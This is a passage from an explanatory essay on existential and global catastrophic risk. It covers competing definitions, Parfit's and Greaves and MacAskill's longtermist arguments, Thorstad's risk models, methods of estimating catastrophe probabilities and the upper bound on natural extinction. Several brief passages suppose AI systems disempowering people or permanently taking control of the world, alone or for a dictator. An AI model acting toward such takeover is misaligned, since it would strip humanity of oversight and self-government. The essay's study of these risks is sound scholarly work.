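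Bostrom and Ćirković deliberately chose a looser definition in 2008. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their description of a risk that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They set rough limits, with 10,000 deaths too few and 10 million enough, and left the cases in between vague. The 1918 influenza easily meets their definition, but it doesn't meet a threshold of deaths among a tenth of the world's population.

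American law has no numerical threshold either. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (U.S. Code, 2022), Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and limited existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment, which a team from RAND, an American research organisation, carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

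For a war or a disease, it makes sense to treat global catastrophe as a stage on the way to extinction. Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a disaster starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone, because people might stop it at any of these points. This works less well for a dictatorship. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, another forum post, suggests that the world could slip into a lasting dystopia with little or no bloodshed or economic damage. If global catastrophes are defined by deaths, some existential catastrophes would then not be global catastrophes.

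### Four cases

The table shows how the definitions apply to four possible events, on the assumption that the dictator kills few people but keeps nearly everyone else poor and afraid for as long as humanity lasts. There is no assumption about how many people 5 °C of warming would kill.

| Definition | Pandemic kills everyone | Nuclear winter kills 60%, recovery takes 500 years | Permanent global dictatorship | 5 °C of warming |
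|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential: human extinction, as in US law | Yes | No | No | Only if everyone dies |
| Existential: lost potential | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the loss is drastic and permanent |
| Existential: lost expected value | Yes | Depends on the chance of recovery | Yes | Depends on the chance of lasting damage |
| Global: a tenth or a quarter of people die | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the number of deaths |
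| Global: the 2008 wording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Global: US law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The nuclear winter is a global catastrophe on every definition, but whether it is also existential depends on the recovery. Someone who knows that civilisation will be back in 500 years can say that humanity kept its potential, but the survivors wouldn't know that. If, on their evidence, they had only a 30% chance of ever rebuilding, and life without rebuilding were worth very little, the expected value of the future would have fallen by almost 70%. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe were a 50% loss of expected value, the war would have been one and the recovery would have been a eucatastrophe.

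Even if recovery were certain, whether the war counts as existential could depend on how long humanity would otherwise last. Five hundred lost years are 0.005% of the ten million in Carl Sagan's calculation, but they would be more than 60% of humanity's future if it had only 800 years left. In the 800-year case, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition would include the war if the lost years were worth nothing, but Greaves's would not, because the last 300 years would be normal and the loss therefore not permanent.

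The disagreement over the dictatorship arises because some definitions depend on deaths. A regime that keeps its victims alive can't be an existential catastrophe if that means extinction, or a global catastrophe if that is defined by a death toll. In American law it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Officials might still overlook it, because dictatorship isn't on Congress's list of example threats. Willis and colleagues come closest to it when they mention that AI systems might leave people disempowered.

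The answers for 5 °C of warming are vague because a temperature describes part of a hazard and doesn't specify the outcome. Willis and colleagues report that 2 °C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic for some places but not globally. They put the probability of more than 4 °C at under 1% and say the results could be catastrophic. If 5 °C of warming killed 15% of people and the rest adapted, it would pass the threshold of a tenth but wouldn't meet any definition of an existential catastrophe. If it permanently cut the population that Earth can support by nine-tenths, it would be existential under the definitions based on potential and expected value, but not under the one based on extinction.

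Warming could also be an existential *risk* without becoming an existential catastrophe. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a study of which institutions deal with which dangers, counts a risk as existential if it has "plausible pathways" to extinction or to a drastic and permanent loss. By that definition, a researcher who expects people to adapt to 5 °C of warming can still call it an existential risk if it could plausibly go much worse.

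### Does the definition need a view of the good?

Anyone who defines existential catastrophe by lost potential or lost value needs some idea of what a good future would be. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* lists a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion as an example of a dystopia. Most people would agree, but a devout follower of that religion might think humanity had fulfilled its potential. The same difficulty arises if conscious machines replace human beings. Greaves thinks this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, but many people would call it the end of humanity.

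Whether even extinction counts as an enormous loss depends partly on whether it is bad that people who could have existed never do, and on how much suffering matters compared with happiness. Some philosophers think human extinction would be good for other animals. Greaves uses extinction as her benchmark for what counts as existential, but acknowledges that people who don't think it very bad would need a different benchmark.

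Defenders have several answers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever people care about and want in the world, so people with different values can all use the definition, though they may then use the same words for different events. Bostrom has argued that nobody yet knows what the best future would be, so humanity should keep its options open and work it out later. This is a good reason to oppose extinction and permanent dictatorship, because both close off nearly every option. It is less useful for judging the case of the ten billion people who are content to stay on Earth, because they might have considered every option and chosen that one.

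Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that scientists might find a purely descriptive definition easier to work with. She doubts that it would settle much, because people with different values would agree on which events to call existential catastrophes but still disagree about how bad those events were. She thinks it more natural to keep the value judgement in the definition and use that definition to choose events, such as an AI-enabled lock-in, which scientists can then study without making value judgements.

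Torres has since argued for several definitions, each for a different purpose. "Human extinction or the collapse of civilisation" is clear enough for the public, while a large loss of expected value may be better for establishing the subject as an academic field. Using different definitions makes probability estimates harder to compare. Anyone who counts lost potential as well as extinction should give existential catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction alone, so two researchers can give very different figures even if they agree about the dangers.

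## Why rank extinction above smaller catastrophes, and does the argument hold?

Researchers who rank extinction far above other disasters mostly do so because of the people who would otherwise have lived afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this argument in 1984, when he compared three outcomes:

- peace
- a war that kills 99% of the world's population
- a war that kills everyone

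Parfit asked whether the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is bigger than the step from that war to extinction. With eight billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the step to extinction was much bigger, because the survivors of the war could rebuild and humanity might then last for millions of years. If Carl Sagan's figure is right, killing the last 1% would also prevent about 500 trillion people from being born.

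The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover, since an irreversible collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Do most people agree?

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him because they would think mainly of the individuals who die, as Schubert (2018) explained in *Psychology of existential risk*, a talk to effective altruists. Schubert and two Oxford colleagues tested this by showing people a slightly altered version of the three outcomes.

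In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people in three samples: the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but they did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that almost wiped people out but allowed recovery. More people found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species instead of humans. Perhaps people tend to think of animals as a species and of humans as individuals, so they give most weight to the deaths when judging human extinction.

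Experiments like these can't settle whether Parfit was right, but they do suggest that a government can't assume its voters share his ranking.

### Bostrom's rule

In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom considered a future in which humanity settles space. Each year of delay wastes some of the lives people could have lived there, while extinction wastes all of them. If that future would end a billion years from now, reaching it 1,000 years late would waste a millionth of it, so someone who wants to maximise total well-being should accept that delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be such a person's "priority number one, two, three and four".

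He later proposed a rule of thumb he called *maxipok*. As *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) states it, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By this rule, a disaster that killed a billion people would matter mainly because it might make an existential catastrophe more likely.

Maxipok does not distinguish between OK outcomes. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if the likely futures vary continuously in value, since people might then do as much good by improving a future humanity would reach anyway.

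### Strong longtermism, premise by premise

Bostrom addressed his argument to total utilitarians. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to persuade people with a wider range of moral views. They define strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future, which can mean everything more than 100 years away. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They are thinking of decisions about how a society or a donor should spend money and which career a person should choose.

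To support this, they need at least one option whose expected far-future benefits greatly exceed the most good money can do in the near future. Their near-future comparison is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill's first premise is that the expected number of future lives is vast. Thornley's summary of their paper gives a simple case in which humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. That chance alone gives 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) expected lives. Space settlement and conscious computer programs could raise the total enormously. By one estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, settling the Milky Way would allow 10³⁶ human lives, so even a 0.01% chance of settling it adds 10³² to the expected number. They take 10²⁴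 as their main estimate, which they consider low, and also work with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes that people never leave Earth and that no computer program is ever conscious.

The second premise is that people can predictably affect the far future. The effects of most actions may fade or become impossible to foresee, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that some states of the world, once reached, tend to last an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, and they think humanity's survival is another. If an action changes which of these states the world ends up in, its effects don't fade.

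The table shows how many future lives they expect $100 to add, depending on the expected size of the future. For AI, the "lives" are a measure of value, because the catastrophe might leave people alive but be as bad as extinction.

| Use of the money | Fall in risk over the next century | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
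| Stronger health systems against pandemics, $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy, $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three save more lives than the bednets' 0.025 on the two larger estimates. On the smallest, only AI does, and the AI figures are the least certain in the table. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for them. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. If both numbers were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the smallest estimate, fewer than bednets would. They consider that combination unreasonable but note that the issue is contentious.

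The argument also applies only to how the next dollar should be spent. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when few funders supported work on AI risk, and they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is plausible.

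So far, the argument concerns which actions do the most good. To reach a conclusion about what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add the principle that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the action breaks no serious moral rule. They think giving to pandemic prevention meets these conditions. Without the condition about moral rules, someone could try to use the argument to justify an atrocity.

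### Thorstad's model

Many people who accept this argument also think the present risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad argues, counterintuitively, that under a range of assumptions, the higher the risk, the less important it is to reduce it.

He starts with a model from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

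V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, V is 4v, because a species with a one-in-five chance of dying out each century can expect to last only about four more centuries, however long it could have lasted in principle.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, while leaving later risks unchanged raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth 5v, which is v for the century itself plus 4v for the expected value of the centuries after it. The expected value of the future therefore rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v.

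The gain would be the same at any other level of risk. If f is the fraction by which the action cuts the risk, the chance of survival rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, so

gain = fr × v/r = fv

If the risk is only 0.1%, cutting it by 10% raises the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points, but survival is then worth 1,000v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only v.

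At ten billion lives a century, 0.1v is still a billion lives, which would cost $4 trillion to save with bednets. But that is far fewer than 10²⁴. If the risk stays at 20% a century, surviving this one leads to about 50 billion lives in expectation. Using that number in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation reduces the return on AI spending from a trillion lives per $100 to 0.05, only twice the return on bednets. The returns for asteroids and pandemics are estimated to be far lower than for bednets.

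Thorstad tries several changes that might help someone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. One is to measure reductions in percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point might be about as hard from 20% as from 2%. But the gain is 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%, so a high risk now makes the cut less valuable.

Another change is to assume that centuries become more valuable as the population grows. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if every century is worth the same, or if a century's value grows in proportion to its number, the square of its number or the cube. Value could grow with the cube if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed.

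| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75,000,000v |

Growth can make the gain enormous, but mainly if one assumes the risk is low. Thorstad also considers a single action that cuts the risk in every future century by a tenth. If the risk starts at 20% per century, even that action is worth only five-ninths of v.

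### Will the risk fall?

A more promising change is to drop the assumption that the risk stays constant. Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to prevent this. If it survives this period, it becomes much safer.

In Thorstad's version, the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Write S for the value of the safe future after that. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then

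gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds v. The rest comes from the better chance of reaching the safe future, whose value, S, can be very large. If the later risk is 0.1% a century, for instance, S is 999v. The next table gives the gain from a 10% cut when the present risk is 20%.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
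|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the gain is 1,600 times what it was under constant risk. With fifty dangerous centuries, the gain falls back to 0.1v. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, they should do nearly anything to improve their odds, but if it lasts a year, they are so unlikely to survive that it makes more sense to enjoy the time they have left.

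If the time of perils is short, a higher risk again deserves more attention, as intuition suggests. With N = 2 and a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth 16v if the present risk is 20%, but about 2v if it is 2%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the risk will soon fall sharply, and Thorstad examines three reasons for thinking it will.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this short on detail. For instance, if a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone's benefit, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, and he thinks the argument needs a far bigger change than that.

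Economic growth might also help if richer societies spend so much more on safety that the risk falls towards zero, which can happen in a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who worry about engineered pandemics and AI think the danger comes from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model's main result also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, and most people in this field complain that they don't.

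Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 over the next century. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection from a hostile superintelligent machine, or from people determined to spread a disease.

Advanced AI might also end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. Thorstad leaves this possibility out because it would need too long a discussion. The omission is large, since anyone who expects AI to transform the world within decades may see AI as the most likely cause of a rapid change in risk, for better or worse.

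His critics also reply that nobody has to be confident that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of his work, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If the chance is 1%, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises it to 1.025%, because the chance of surviving to 2100 grows by a fortieth, from 80% to 82%. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the gain is worth about 2,500v.

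The critique adds that even a constant risk may be lower than people think. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, the same as with a steady risk of 0.017% a year. That rate is much nearer to Ng's figure than to Stern's because humanity would almost certainly not survive 10,000 years if Stern's were right.

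The critics' reply is a strong objection to concluding from Thorstad's model that preventing extinction is unimportant. It is a weaker objection to his main point, that a high estimate of present risk doesn't by itself make prevention astronomically valuable. The 2,500v comes almost entirely from the 1% chance of a very safe future, and someone who thinks that chance is one in a million would get 0.25v. Thorstad argues in a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), that published calculations contain errors, and that correcting them may lower the value of prevention enough to threaten the whole case.

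### People who would never exist

All these calculations count a life that never begins as a loss. People who hold *person-affecting* views in ethics reject this, usually because they think one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. On this view, the only loss in Parfit's final step is the deaths of the remaining 80 million people, so the 99% war does nearly all the damage.

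Greaves and MacAskill answer with a different kind of catastrophe, in which an AI system or a dictator with AI takes permanent control of the world. An enormous number of people might still live under that regime, and making their lives better is good on most views, including many person-affecting ones. Southan (2022), summarising a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, describes this as improving the average well-being of a future population whose size is roughly fixed.

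People who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness, and who may therefore think extinction the lesser evil, can give the same answer. It defends strong longtermism, but it means giving up the special rank of extinction. Someone persuaded by it would have more reason to fear a permanent dictatorship than the death of the last 1% of humanity.

Some philosophers argue that extinction would also be especially bad because it would leave humanity's projects unfinished for ever and end every culture and family. A person could accept this without believing that it is good to create more happy people. On this view, the last 80 million deaths would be worse than 80 million deaths in a war that others survive, but the argument gives no reason to think them trillions of times worse.

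### Tiny probabilities and small benefits

The largest numbers in Greaves and MacAskill's argument come from unlikely futures, and any single action has only a slight chance of affecting those futures. The argument may therefore require fanaticism, the willingness to give up a large, certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

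Part of their answer comes from a puzzle by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain. You would probably exchange that for a 99.9% chance of saving a million, and then exchange that for a very slightly smaller chance of saving a billion. After enough of these exchanges, you would have almost no chance of saving anyone, though the number you might save would be enormous. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse to accept a very slightly lower probability, no matter how many more lives you could save. That seems unreasonable too.

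Greaves and MacAskill also say that the probabilities need not be so small. On their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear cycle helmets to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and this isn't considered fanatical. The argument is stronger for governments than for individuals, because a $10,000 donation would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

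Karri Heikkinen raises a related objection in a GPI working paper, arguing that strong longtermism conflicts with views on which small benefits to many people can't always outweigh a large benefit to one. Slightly lowering the risk of extinction does very little for any particular future person, while a bednet may save a particular child's life. If only the strength of each individual's claim counts, the child should come first, however many future people there are.

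Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also imply that people needn't vote or cut their carbon emissions, since those acts do almost nothing for any one person either. They concede in a footnote that their examples don't involve giving up a chance to save many identified people. This gap is serious because a government that moved money from hospitals to asteroid detection might be giving up such a chance.

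### What present lives alone can justify

Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention avoids most of these disputes because it rests on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a country of 300 million people will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death. A programme that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone by one in a million would save 300 of its citizens in expectation, so it would be worth up to $3 billion to the country even if nobody cared about future generations. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be cheap enough to justify in this way.

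Counting only the eight billion people now alive greatly changes the results of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. Their $1 billion for AI safety would save 80,000 lives in expectation, assuming that the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone. That is $12,500 a life, which is cheap by a rich government's standards but about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The pandemic programme would cost about $69 million a life and the asteroid search about $45 billion. Neither would pass the imagined country's test by preventing extinction alone, though better health systems would also save people in ordinary epidemics.

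A government that follows this method stops spending on prevention when the next dollar does too little for its own citizens, even if trillions of future lives depend on that spending. It also treats Parfit's war that kills 99% of people as 99% as bad as extinction, so it has good reason to spend on preventing both but almost no reason to put extinction first.

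## How do researchers estimate the chance of catastrophe?

Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't estimate its chance by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Even lesser global catastrophes are too rare for past events to supply reliable figures, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out.

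Researchers have published many estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the claims treat a probability as a frequency, such as the number of large eruptions per million years, but in this field a probability is more often a degree of belief. The researcher starts with a first guess, called a *prior*, and revises it as evidence comes in. Two careful people with different priors can therefore reach different figures from the same evidence.

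The claims also concern different events. Some are about extinction, some about the collapse of civilisation, and some only about whether a hazard occurs. For example, RAND's figure of under 1% is the chance of more than 4 °C of warming, not the chance of a catastrophe.

### Ten methods

Beard and colleagues sorted the estimates by method. They rated ten methods on four points: how rigorously each uses the available evidence, how well it deals with uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy and communication. The ratings are informal, and the three researchers did not always agree on them.

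| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Historical records and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
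| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Bayesian networks, adapted scientific models and structured discussion did best overall, but all three methods are hard for a small group to use. This helps explain why so many published figures come from easier methods. In the review, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

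### Arguments that need almost no evidence

The *doomsday argument* tries to predict how long humanity will last from how long it has lasted already. Suppose you are equally likely to live at any point in human history. There is then only a 2.5% chance that you live in the last 2.5% of it. If humanity is 200,000 years old and 97.5% of its history is over, the time remaining is

200,000 × 2.5 / 97.5 ≈ 5,100 years

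In 1993 J. Richard Gott used a doomsday argument to estimate that humanity has a less than 2.5% chance of dying out within the next 5,100 years. Another author used one to estimate a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. The results depend on whether one counts years or people, and on how one expects the danger to vary over time.

It is odd that anyone could learn so much about extinction from the doomsday argument without knowing anything about weapons or viruses. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, argues that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know about, and he uses a version of this principle to counter the argument. Beard and colleagues see one modest use for such arguments, in helping to choose a prior. Evidence about extinction is so scarce that the prior can determine the answer, whereas in most sciences later evidence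 outweighs a poor prior.

### Records and chains of events

For hazards that have struck before, researchers can start from the record of past events. For example, they can estimate how often very large eruptions have happened and assume that the rate will continue. If the record contains only smaller disasters, they can assume a mathematical relationship between size and frequency and extend it to larger ones, as Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did for deaths from biological weapons. The estimate then depends heavily on the relationship they assume, because there are no data on disasters that large.

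A short record can also mislead. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, the chance of seeing none in a century is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, so someone with a hundred years of data would probably find no strikes and underestimate the danger. The risk modeller Gordon Woo recommends counting near misses as well. If several asteroids passed close by in that century, zero would no longer be a sensible estimate of the rate. Other scholars have studied nuclear war in the same way.

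Another approach is to break an event that has never happened into steps that have happened before. In an article about a moratorium on experiments that make influenza more transmissible, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes and spreads. Ron Fouchier, who had studied how influenza passes between ferrets, used the same simple model with different numbers, and his result differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

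*Fault trees*, which come from safety engineering, extend this idea to several routes. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards, asking which failures would have to happen together and which would be enough alone. Suppose a false alarm leads to a nuclear launch only if a satellite system and a radar system both fail on the same day, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if the two systems run on the same software, a satellite failure might make a radar failure 50% likely. The chance of both would then be 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200, fifty times higher. *Bayesian networks* can include such dependencies, but the analyst has to supply a probability for every link. By 2020 nobody had applied them directly to existential risk, though researchers had used them to model catastrophic floods in China.

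A fault tree can help people decide what to do even when its estimate of the total chance of failure is doubtful. In this example, it would be a reason to give the two systems different software.

Large scientific models, such as those used by climate scientists and epidemiologists, are based on more evidence than the other methods. But researchers built most of them to study more likely outcomes, so catastrophes appear only in the most extreme results, where it is hard to tell a real danger from a fault in the model. Adapting a model properly to study catastrophes requires people who know it very well, and few of them work at existential-risk centres.

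### How dangerous is nature?

The best-supported figure in the field is an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) derived it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species that faced a high risk every year would be unlikely to last that long. This approach doesn't depend on a list of hazards, so it also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered.

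Let m be the chance of natural extinction in any one year, and assume that it stays the same. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row is

(1 − m)^200,000

To find the rate at which survival would have had only a 10% chance, set this equal to 0.1 and solve for m:

m = 1 − 0.1^(1/200,000) ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000

At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting as long as it has. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a continuous version of the formula, e^(−mt), which gives practically the same answer. The table shows the result for other starting points and stricter standards. The limit is weaker if a rate is rejected only when it would have made survival a one-in-a-million chance.

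| Starting point | Years survived | Survival had a 10% chance | 1% chance | One-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

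The 10% column means that the chance of survival would be 10% if the rate were 1 in 87,000. It does not mean that there is a 90% chance the true rate is lower, because that also depends on how likely different rates seemed beforehand. Someone who began with a strong belief in high rates would need more evidence to conclude that the rate is low.

A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 1 in 870 a century. The two-million-year record gives about 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural risks over the next century. But using the longer record assumes that earlier human species faced about the same risk as *Homo sapiens*.

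Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the limit against other evidence. Their highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or roughly one every 30 million years.

Large volcanic eruptions are the one difficult case. Eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years, by a recent estimate. If each one killed everyone, the yearly extinction rate would be well above 1 in 87,000. But the worst eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time either. Eruptions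 on the scale linked to mass extinctions happen only every 20 to 30 million years.

The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for less than a century, so its survival over its first 200,000 years is not evidence about the danger they pose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough comparison using President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in all-out war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times even the weakest limit in the table. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a supposition, but the comparison shows that even a small chance of extinction from human activity can exceed the natural risk.

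Some hazards are only partly natural. Air travel and crowded cities can spread a disease that would once have died out locally. The limit is still somewhat informative in these cases. Anyone who claims that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must also accept that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous.

### Can survivors trust their own history?

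Any species able to study its history will find that it has survived so far, even if it was extremely lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that researchers who rely on observed frequencies, including those in the geological record, will therefore systematically underestimate the chance of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this problem could distort their result. They added a step that humans had to reach before they could study their own past, such as the invention of language or science. If this step happens at random, the 10% limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, even when the step normally takes far longer than 200,000 years. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few populations that reach the step before dying out would mostly reach it early, and so would look back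 on a short history.

The limit fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because no early observers are then possible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable hard to believe, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

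Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that the record needs no correction. In his view, people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. He accepts that a surviving population will tend to find unusually few eruptions in its past, but thinks his opponents overlook that its survival is also evidence.

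Suppose an eruption may occur in each of 11 periods, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The inhabitants look back over the 11 periods and find exactly one eruption. The next table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period.

| | Chance of eruption is 1/2 | Chance is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% |
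| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The worry comes from the middle row, which shows that, if life survived, a single eruption is about four times as likely under the higher chance as under the lower one. When the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period, survivors will typically have seen one in every 11 periods, so the observed frequency is 5.5 times too low, the figure Ćirković and colleagues give for this case. But the top row shows that survival is about 280 times as likely under the lower chance, because worlds with so many deadly eruptions hardly ever have survivors. Taken together, the evidence favours a chance of 1/11 by about 72 to 1, which matches the frequency the inhabitants observed.

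This is no accident of the numbers. With n periods, k eruptions, a chance p of an eruption in each period and a chance q of surviving one, the probability of the whole history is

n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

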